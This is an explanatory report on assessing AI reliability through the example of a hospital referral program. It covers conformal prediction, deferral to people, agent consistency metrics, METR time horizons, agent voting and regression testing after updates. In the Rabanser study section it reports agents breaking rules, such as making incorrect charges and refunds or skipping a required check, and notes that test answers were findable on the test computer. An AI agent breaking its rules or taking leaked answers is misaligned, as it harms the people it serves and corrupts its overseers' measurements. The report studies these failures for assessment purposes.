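The proof does not require the program to be accurate. An inaccurate program returns larger sets, which may be too vague to use. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably contained the right class of cell but often also included unlikely ones.

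### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the sets are always right for the larger group and always wrong for the smaller one, they still meet the guarantee. Error rates can also vary with the size of the set. If half the sets name a single clinic, those could be wrong 20% of the time and the guarantee would still hold, as long as the larger sets were never wrong.

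No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about the data, because almost none of the held-out letters are exactly like the new one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that even a guarantee for every subgroup above a certain size would require prediction sets too large to be useful.

The 90% is also an average over the held-out samples the hospital might have drawn. With about 1,000 held-out cases, the true figure for one system is usually between 88% and 92%.

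Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and its effect on reliability is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested conformal prediction on eight tasks using supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each task had a 90% target and used held-out cases from February to July 2020. On later records, the prediction sets contained the right answer only 12% of the time for one task and nearly 100% of the time for another. The worst failures came from models that relied heavily on one input, such as a transaction number, whose old values rarely recurred. Standard tests for distribution shift detected it in all eight tasks, so they couldn't show which would fail.

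### Strengthening the guarantee

The hospital can get a guarantee for each of several groups by running the method on each group separately, provided every group has enough held-out cases. If 50 of the 999 letters are handwritten, the true figure for handwritten letters could easily be anywhere from 81% to 97%. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups, such as handwritten letters and letters about older patients. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that such methods can require a lot of computation for each new case.

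If the hospital knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can reweight the held-out cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a program that diagnoses diseases from scans. Half the held-out scans are of infants, but only 5% of scans in real use are. Each infant's scan should count as 0.1 of a case and each adult's as 1.9. This works only if the relationship between scans and diseases has stayed the same. Even then, 1,000 scans with these weights are only about as informative as 550 with equal weights.

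An unknown shift is harder to correct. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, used unlabeled new cases to recover some of the lost reliability, but the sets became larger. Lee found that a method that keeps adjusting its threshold restored the target rate but made the sets substantially less informative. Such methods usually need the right answer soon after each prediction, which would be difficult to provide for the referral program because nobody rereads the routine pile.

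### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper in which Chow worked out when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from abstaining. Passing more cases to people reduces the system's errors but gives them more work.

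Suppose the referral program gives each letter a calibrated probability of being urgent, and marks it routine if that is below 50%. Over ten weeks, about 9,000 letters go into the routine pile, 12 of which are urgent. The hospital could ask a nurse to read the letters in the pile with the highest probabilities:

| Nurse reads letters with a probability of at least | Letters read in ten weeks | Urgent letters among them | Urgent letters left in the pile |
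|---|---|---|---|
| No letters read | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 7 |
| 2% | 100 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 11 | 1 |
| 0% (whole pile) | 9,000 | 12 | 0 |

If *r* is the burden of reading a letter and *m* is the harm from missing an urgent one, in the same units, a letter with probability *p* of being urgent is worth reading when *p* × *m* > *r*, or *p* > *r*/*m*. If the hospital thinks it worth reading up to 50 letters to catch one urgent one, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The nurse then reads ten letters a week. If the nurse recognises all nine urgent letters, the miss rate falls from 1.2% to 0.3%. If the nurse overlooks two of them, it falls to 0.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would mean reading another 200 letters to find two more urgent ones, which exceeds the hospital's limit of 50 letters for each urgent one.

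This calculation relies on good calibration. If letters given a 1% probability of being urgent were actually urgent 5% of the time, they would stay in the pile when the nurse ought to read them. The result is also uncertain because it rests on so few letters. For three misses in 1,000 urgent letters, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.06% to 0.9%.

Conformal prediction can set the threshold without relying on calibration. The hospital holds out 999 urgent letters and scores each as 1 minus the program's stated probability that it is urgent. For an allowance of 0.3%, the threshold is the 997th smallest score. The program may leave a new letter in the pile unread only if the letter's score is above this threshold. On average, the program will leave at most 0.3% of future urgent letters unread, provided they are exchangeable with the held-out ones. With 999 held-out letters, the smallest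 allowance that lets the program leave anything unread is 0.1%.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested this kind of referral with a program that looks for prostate cancer in tissue samples. On 794 samples from the laboratory and scanners that had supplied its training data, the program alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction it made one, but it referred 22% of the samples to a pathologist. On 179 samples of unusual tissue, conformal prediction reduced the errors from 44 to 3, but the program referred 80% of the samples. These counts exclude any mistakes the pathologists would make. With a new scanner, the error rate exceeded every limit they tried, though a statistical check could detect the change after 49 samples.

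*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied an AI system to 122,969 past breast screening examinations in Norway and estimated the effect of having radiologists read only the more suspicious ones. If they had skipped examinations with AI scores of 1 to 5 out of 10, they would have had half as many to read, and the share of examinations in which they found cancer would have fallen only from 0.61% to 0.60%. If they had read only those that scored 10, the share would have fallen to 0.53%, and they would have missed about one in eight of the cancers they had detected.

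*READY or Not* (2026) points out that the share of cases a system passes on doesn't show whether the arrangement is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases afterwards. A patient whose urgent letter waits three weeks for the nurse may be no better off than if it had gone in the routine pile. A nurse may also be the wrong person to ask. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes handing a case to a clinician from asking for more information about the patient. If the second page of a letter is missing, the program should ask the family doctor to resend it.

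## Assessing AI agents that carry out whole tasks

The referral program does one thing with each letter. Suppose the hospital is considering an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. The agent would read an urgent letter, find the patient's record, choose a clinic, book an appointment and write to the patient. The hospital would count a run as a success only if the right patient gets the right appointment and a correct letter.

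### What repeated runs reveal

Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails the same 10% of tasks, while the other has a 10% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. A test has to run each task more than once to tell them apart.

| Attempts at each task | Tasks the consistent agent never fails | Tasks the erratic agent never fails | Tasks the erratic agent gets right at least once |
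|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 99.99% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | over 99.999% |

Testers write pass^*k* for the share of tasks that an agent gets right on all of *k* attempts, and pass@*k* for the share it gets right at least once. Pass@*k* is the useful measure if someone can recognise a failed attempt and start again before it does harm. If the agent's letters go straight to patients, pass^*k* matters more. An agent that fails on the same tasks each time is also easier to manage. If all its failures involve patients with two records, for example, the hospital can have a clerk handle those patients.

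The assessor has to calculate pass^*k* for each task before averaging. Raising the overall 90% to the eighth power would give 43% for both agents, which is wrong for the consistent one. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs at a task, the usual estimate of its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

For four successes in five runs and *k* = 2, this gives 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but that method slightly overestimates on average. Estimating pass^8 from five runs requires further assumptions.

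### How errors build up over a long task

If an agent has a chance *e* of making a mistake at each step, the mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, the agent completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Mistakes per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

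If a booking takes 20 steps and the hospital wants 99% of bookings to be right, the agent can make a mistake on only about one step in 2,000.

This calculation doesn't hold when the agent can recover from mistakes. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of them, its chance of success becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in 100 but repairs 90% of its mistakes completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Recovery is easiest when the mistake causes a visible error, as when the booking system rejects a clinic code that doesn't exist. The agent gets no such error if it opens the record of another patient with the same name, and it can't take back a letter that has already gone out.

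The formula also underestimates how often an agent succeeds when its mistakes cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half its tasks and a mistake on 2% of steps in the other half. It still averages one mistake per 100 steps, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks. An assessor should therefore test whole tasks, and use error rates for single steps mainly to find where the agent goes wrong.

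### Four parts of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, a division they borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They score each part from 0 to 1.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2*p̂* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p̂* is the share of runs at a task that succeed |
| Resource consistency | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for costs such as time and money |
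| Robustness | accuracy under altered conditions / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | 1 − Brier score |
| Compliance | share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the violations, counting low as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1 |
| Safety | 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm severity) |

An agent scores 1 for outcome consistency on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or in none. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with only five runs per task it averages 0.2, because on some tasks it succeeds or fails in at least four of the runs by chance.

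Consistency also covers which actions an agent takes and in what order. Suppose an agent searches, opens a record and makes a booking on one run, but opens a record, searches and makes a booking on the next. It used each action the same number of times in both runs, so it scores 1 for action frequency. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits across three actions, so it scores only 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, for order.

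Compliance counts broken rules even when no harm follows. If the hospital's agent books the right appointment but skips the date-of-birth check its instructions require, it has still broken a rule. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but they report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format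 of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They asked each agent how confident it was after it finished, and used a language model to judge violations.

### What improved and what did not

Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The agents' calibration and compliance improved noticeably. Discrimination between successes and failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations.

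Agents that could solve a task often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, gives scores for all 15 agents. Their accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it usually fails. A consistency score therefore means little without the agent's accuracy.

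The fault results are good evidence that agents can recover from faults. If a fault had always ruined the task, the agents would have lost at least about a fifth of their successes. Twelve of the 15 kept at least 95% of them. But the faults were ones an agent can easily notice, such as failed connections. Many models had more trouble with reworded instructions, even though the meaning stayed the same.

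The violations look more serious on the tracker than in the paper, which describes most of them as low to moderate in severity. Ten of the 15 agents have a harm-severity score of 0.50 or less, which means their average violation was of at least medium severity.

The Princeton researchers also list errors they fixed for the final version, which show how easily a test of agents can go wrong. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results across its five runs, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or in copies on the web. A missing software package made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

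Developers have released stronger models since. According to the tracker, the researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the study also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can fall short of that standard and still be consistent, so the result doesn't show how the two would score on Rabanser's measures.

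### Objections to the breakdown

One objection is that agents will become reliable once they are capable enough. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. Their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect that because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

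The overall score is also less separate from capability than intended. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises by 30 points, its overall reliability rises by 10 points, even though its confidence ratings still don't distinguish failures from successes. This makes the small gains in reliability more striking. But robustness makes up a third of the score and was already near its maximum for most agents, so it had little room to improve.

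The benchmarks are narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. If an agent succeeded on all 26 τ-bench tasks, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 11% of such tasks. More runs of the same 26 tasks wouldn't lower that limit much. The researchers also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and results might differ with another. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

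Consistency is not always desirable either. Someone asking for story ideas doesn't want the same ones every time, and an agent that knows several ways to do a task may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues let assessors leave out measures that don't suit the job. For the hospital's agent, assessors could reasonably ignore the order in which it opens records but insist that the same letter always leads to the same clinic.

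### Time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR measures agents by the length of task they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed in half of its attempts. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

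Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Progress has been very fast, but an agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. The 50% figure also combines the two kinds of failure described above. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

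Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's type of curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Both of GPT-5's figures fit if *b* is about 0.8. The table extends that curve to higher success rates, and compares it with the compounding formula for an agent that has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task.

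| Success rate | METR's type of curve | Constant chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

The measured 80% horizon is shorter than compounding predicts, probably because some short tasks are hard for the agent for reasons other than length. The 99% figures are only extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For example, if the scoring marked every attempt at one task in 50 as a failure, no agent could reach 99%.

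*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to treat time horizons with caution. Its reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that 2-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Where difficulty hardly changes with length, a small change in the required success rate can change the horizon a lot.

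METR has found very similar trends in horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. This supports the view that reliability follows capability after a delay. If both of GPT-5's horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would have reached 2 hours 17 minutes after about nine months. On the extrapolated curve, the 99% horizon would have taken about two and a half years to reach that length. Rabanser and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they mostly measure how agents fail, whereas horizons measure how often they fail.

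### How uncertain the horizons are

These horizons are rough estimates. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), testers had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the other 26 would take. Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its old tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

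The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short.

Tasks that a computer can score are also tidier than most work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of real two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

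In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam puts OpenAI's own 80% horizon at about 12 minutes. The METR horizons in this comparison are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible. If a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success, and even the best agent's 80% horizon would be close to zero. Still, a gap this large is a good reason for the hospital to test an agent on its own bookings.

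### Whether more agents help

Developers often divide a task among several agents, or have several do the same task and take a vote. Dividing the task brings back the compounding problem. If one agent finds the record, another chooses the clinic and a third makes the booking, and each is right 98% of the time, all three are right about 94% of the time. A later agent may catch an earlier mistake or pass it on.

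*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting in a system that looks up official hazard warnings for chemicals. Three models each read the same saved web pages for nine substances, ten times per substance. The system kept each warning that at least two models reported, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. No model failed on the two substances with a single warning. The table shows the results for the other seven and estimates for a mix in which 80% of substances have several warnings.

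| | Failures on the seven substances | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 34% to 38% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote did far better than the two weaker models but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. Two weak models that make the same mistake can outvote a strong one. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore advise comparing a group of agents with its best member instead of its average one. The ranges may be too narrow, because the runs come in groups of ten per substance. When the team counted each substance once, it couldn't distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's.

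The system that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability *v*, and at least two of the three agents fail with probability *q*, the whole system fails with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*q*

so adding agents can't bring the total below *v*. With *v* at 5%, the estimate for the vote, calculated from the three models' separate results, rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which is hardly better than Gemini alone. The vote's one failure came about in a similar way. A server error removed Gemini's answer, which left two models that had to agree, and one of them omitted a warning.

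Shared failures matter for agents as they do for separately written versions of a program. Tunctürk and colleagues varied the share of the best model's failures that also affect the other two. Raising it from none to all increased the upper estimate for the vote only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The increase was small because the best model hardly ever failed and so had few failures to share. The greater danger to the vote is that the two weaker models fail together.

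If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they should have failed together on about three of the 70 runs, but they never did. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and Qwen's were on three others. With only seven substances, there was a 57% chance that Gemini's would not be one of Qwen's three. If it had been, the vote would have failed on about 7 runs instead of 1.

A system can also pass a case to a person whenever its agents disagree. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. In their data, at least one model failed in 37 of the 70 runs, so a person would have had to check more than half of them. Replacing the weakest model would greatly reduce that work.

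Voting and checking disagreements do not help when every agent starts from the same mistake. If the hospital's first agent opens the wrong patient's record, three booking agents may all agree on the wrong appointment.

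## Keeping an assessment valid after the system changes

The hospital's figure of 1.2% applies to one version of its referral program and to one year's mix of letters. When either changes, the hospital has to decide how much of its evidence still applies. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, and that the developer should record each change and retest the parts it affects. Retesting everything would be safest, but another change may come before the tests are finished.

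### What survives each kind of change

| What changes | Example | Evidence that survives | Evidence the hospital needs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world, while the model stays frozen | More practices send poor scans | Miss rates for each kind of letter | The mix of letters |
| The model, because its developer retrains it | The developer adds last year's letters to the training data | Labelled test letters and the survey of the mix | Miss rates and confidence thresholds |
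| A part that comes from a supplier | A company replaces the language model inside the booking agent | Separate tests of the other parts | Tests of the whole system |
| The system, through its own learning or memory | The agent stores notes about each practice | Evidence about the update procedure | Tests of the system in its present state |

If the program is frozen, the hospital can often reweight its existing results for a new mix of letters instead of running another test. Miss rates in the stress test of the new template were 1.5% on good scans and 9.4% on poor ones. At those rates, a rise in poor scans from 10% to 30% of letters would raise the expected miss rate from 2.3% to 3.9%.

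Reweighting works only while the right answer for each letter stays the same. Suppose the hospital decides that a certain kind of cough is now urgent, so five more letters a week count as urgent, and the program always marks them routine. The program then misses about 6 of 105 urgent letters, or 5.9%, although neither it nor the letters have changed.

The hospital may not know when a supplier changes something. A newer model can also be worse at a particular job, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was at stating its confidence. Pan and colleagues describe a case where a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single part appears to have failed. The hospital can require its supplier to keep a fixed version and give notice of changes. It can also run the same 200 letters through the system every night. If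 the system contains no randomness, even one different answer shows that something has changed.

### Why a better version can fail on old cases

Retraining is meant to raise the average score, and it adjusts parameters that many answers depend on, so it can make some right answers wrong. For example, a new version might miss 9 of the 1,000 test letters instead of 12. If the old version had marked 6 of those 9 correctly, the update has corrected 9 mistakes and introduced 6.

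The new mistakes can do more harm than the old ones because people adapt to a program's weaknesses. If a nurse checks every handwritten letter because the old version misread handwriting, nobody will catch new misses among the typed ones. Confidence thresholds can also stop working. A letter the old version gave a 2% chance of being urgent might get 0.5% from the new one, which would put it below the threshold for the nurse to read it.

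Retraining can also trade one kind of error for another. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a system that decides whether a retrained medical model should replace the current one. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested every version on the same 4,067 patients. From one version to the next, the share of sepsis cases that the model caught fell from 80.9% to 70.2%, while the share of patients without sepsis that it correctly cleared rose from 88.1% to 95.0%. The newer version misses 56% more sepsis cases, but it is right more often overall if fewer than 39% of patients have sepsis. Both versions had an AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, of 0.922, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change.

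The researchers designed this series of updates to test their system and mixed in data from another hospital, so the results show that such regressions can happen, but not how often. Public records don't help much with that question. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but that database records individual events, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one.

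### How long it takes to notice a worse version

Suppose an update doubles the program's miss rate from 1.2% to 2.4%. If the hospital tests the two versions on separate samples, it needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

urgent letters for each version, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons between equally good versions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The answer is about 1,920, or 2,000 in round numbers. That is 20 weeks' supply, and the panel would have to read 20,000 letters to find them.

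If the developer updates the program every week, each version reads only about 100 urgent letters before the next one replaces it. A week without a miss shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3%. The hospital could set an alarm to go off whenever a version misses four or more letters in a week. At the old miss rate, the alarm would go off falsely about once in 30 weeks, but it would catch a version with twice that rate only 22% of the time. Combining 20 weeks of results gives enough letters, but it measures the average miss rate of 20 versions, 19 of which are no longer in use.

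Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If each update raises the miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, twelve updates double it. Detecting a single increase of this size would take about 190,000 urgent letters per version, or 37 years' supply. The hospital should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that makers of AI medical devices make both comparisons.

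### Comparing versions before release

The hospital needs far fewer letters if both versions read the same ones, as in its comparison with the rival program. Suppose the new version misses 24 letters in 1,000, including 10 of the 12 that the old version misses. About 870 urgent letters then give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital already has 1,000 labelled letters, so it can run this comparison in an afternoon. Engineers call this a regression test because it repeats old tests to check whether an update broke something that used to work.

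The saved letters become less useful each time the hospital reuses them. Suppose a version passes if it misses at most 17 of the 1,000. A version with a true miss rate of 2.4% has about an 8.5% chance of passing. If the developer submits ten such versions and their misses are unrelated, there is a 59% chance that at least one passes. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. The hospital could keep its letters secret, tell the developer only whether each version passed, and regularly replace some of the letters with recent ones.

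Afdideh and colleagues compare each new version with a fixed reference, which stops small losses from accumulating. Their reference caught 72.3% of sepsis cases, and they allowed a drop of 1.5 points. When a version caught only 70.2%, the system sent it to clinicians for review. The system then approved the next version, which caught only 69.7%. That approval is hard to reconcile with the 1.5-point limit.

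A regression test can't show how the new version handles letters unlike the saved ones. The hospital can check this in shadow mode, running the new version alongside the old one for a while without acting on the new version's marks. To compare the two versions, the panel needs to read only the letters on which they disagree. If they disagree on 1% of letters, the panel reads about 90 of the 9,000 letters that arrive in nine weeks. But if doctors would write differently once the hospital acted on the new version's marks, shadow mode won't show how it handles those letters.

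A staged release limits the damage from anything these tests overlook. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* describes the usual steps in hospitals. Staff log the change, test it, and release it to a few users, whom they monitor closely before releasing it to everyone. They decide beforehand what would make them return to the old version. If the referral program's new version handles 10% of the post for four weeks, it will read about 40 urgent letters. A version that misses 20% of urgent letters would miss about eight of these, enough to notice if somebody checks. A version that misses 2.4% would miss about one, which could easily be chance. Staged release therefore protects patients from large regressions much better than from small ones.

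Returning to the old version helps only if it still works. Afdideh and colleagues' system therefore decides separately whether to release the new version and whether the one in use is still safe. In one scenario with badly corrupted data, the new version was unfit for release and the one in use was failing too. The hospital would then need enough staff to sort the letters by hand.

### Detecting drift without labels

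A drift detector checks for changes in the inputs, so nobody has to label them. Afdideh and colleagues' detector compares 34 measurements, such as temperature and laboratory results, between earlier and more recent patients. For each measurement, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, 83% of batches would set off at least one false alarm. They therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Their drift score appears to be the share of measurements that have shifted, and the lowest alarm level is 0.30.

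The detector was tested on real data, using batches of patients from the same hospital and from a different one. The AUROC for telling the two hospitals apart was 0.82 with 25 patients in a batch and 1.00 with 100 or more. At the 0.30 level, the detector caught every batch of 500 or more from the other hospital and raised no false alarms on 100 batches from the same hospital. Having no false alarms in 100 batches is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, or one or two a year if the hospital checks weekly.

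A detector of this kind detects only changes in the inputs. It wouldn't detect the hospital's new rule about coughs, because the letters stay the same. It can't detect a bad retraining either, and the drift score was zero when the sepsis model's catch rate fell to 70.2%. It can also raise an alarm when the program is performing well, as happened in Lee's supply-chain study.

The hospital could instead monitor how many letters the program marks urgent, but this is a poor guide to misses. The count is about 100 a week and typically varies by about nine, while a doubling of the miss rate would lower it by only about one. When a drift alarm sounds, the hospital still needs the panel to label a fresh sample.

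### Carrying confidence over from the old version

After a failure and a repair, engineers have to decide how much more testing the system needs. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies this question for the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. The shutdown system had to handle about 4,600 test demands without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If it failed the test, the regulator planned to treat the repaired system as new and repeat the same test. This seemed cautious because it gave no credit for earlier successes.

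Littlewood and Wright showed that it wasn't always cautious, because it also ignored the bad news of the failure. The table gives the number of further demands the repaired system would have to handle without failing, under two versions of the requirement:

| Demand on which the first failure occurs | To be 99% confident of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | To have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 |
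|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

They prefer the requirement in the right-hand column because operators want to know how the system will perform, and because under that requirement a failed test always leads to a longer test.

Both columns assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This assumption is cautious in giving no credit for removing a fault, but Littlewood and Wright admit that a bad repair could make the system much worse, which their model leaves out. The omission matters more for a learned program, because retraining can change every parameter.

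Later methods let the assessor state how likely it is that the change did no harm. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that carries over confidence from safe operation before a change, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. In a simplified example, the old version has read 30,000 urgent letters without a serious miss, so the hospital is 95% confident that the version's rate of serious misses is below one in 10,000. The hospital is also 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15% (5% + 10%). Before the new version has read any letters, the hospital can therefore be at least 85% confident that it meets the same limit.

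The new version could still be very bad in the remaining 15% of cases, so under the worst-case reasoning of conservative Bayesian inference, the chance of a serious miss on its first urgent letter could be as high as 15%. After 1,000 urgent letters without a serious miss, the chance on the next one is at most about one in 6,200, compared with about one in 1,000 for an assessor who started with no opinion. Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and colleagues use similar reasoning to plan staged releases of driverless cars, which limit early risk while evidence of safe driving builds up.

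The weak point is the 90% confidence that the update did no harm. A better average score can't justify that confidence, because serious misses are too rare to affect the average much. Running both versions on a large set of dangerous letters would give more relevant evidence.

### Systems that change themselves

If the program learned from its letters every night, each version would read only about 20 urgent letters before the next update. That is too few for a useful test, so the hospital would have to assess the update procedure instead. Pan and colleagues would treat each update that a system keeps as a repair, with its own version number and new tests.

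A record of past updates gives some evidence about the next one. If 50 updates in a row have been harmless, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's track record gives a 51 in 52 chance that the next will be harmless too. But the chance that the next 50 will all be harmless is only about one half. Both figures hold only if the hospital would have noticed a harmful update, which is doubtful when each version reads so few urgent letters.

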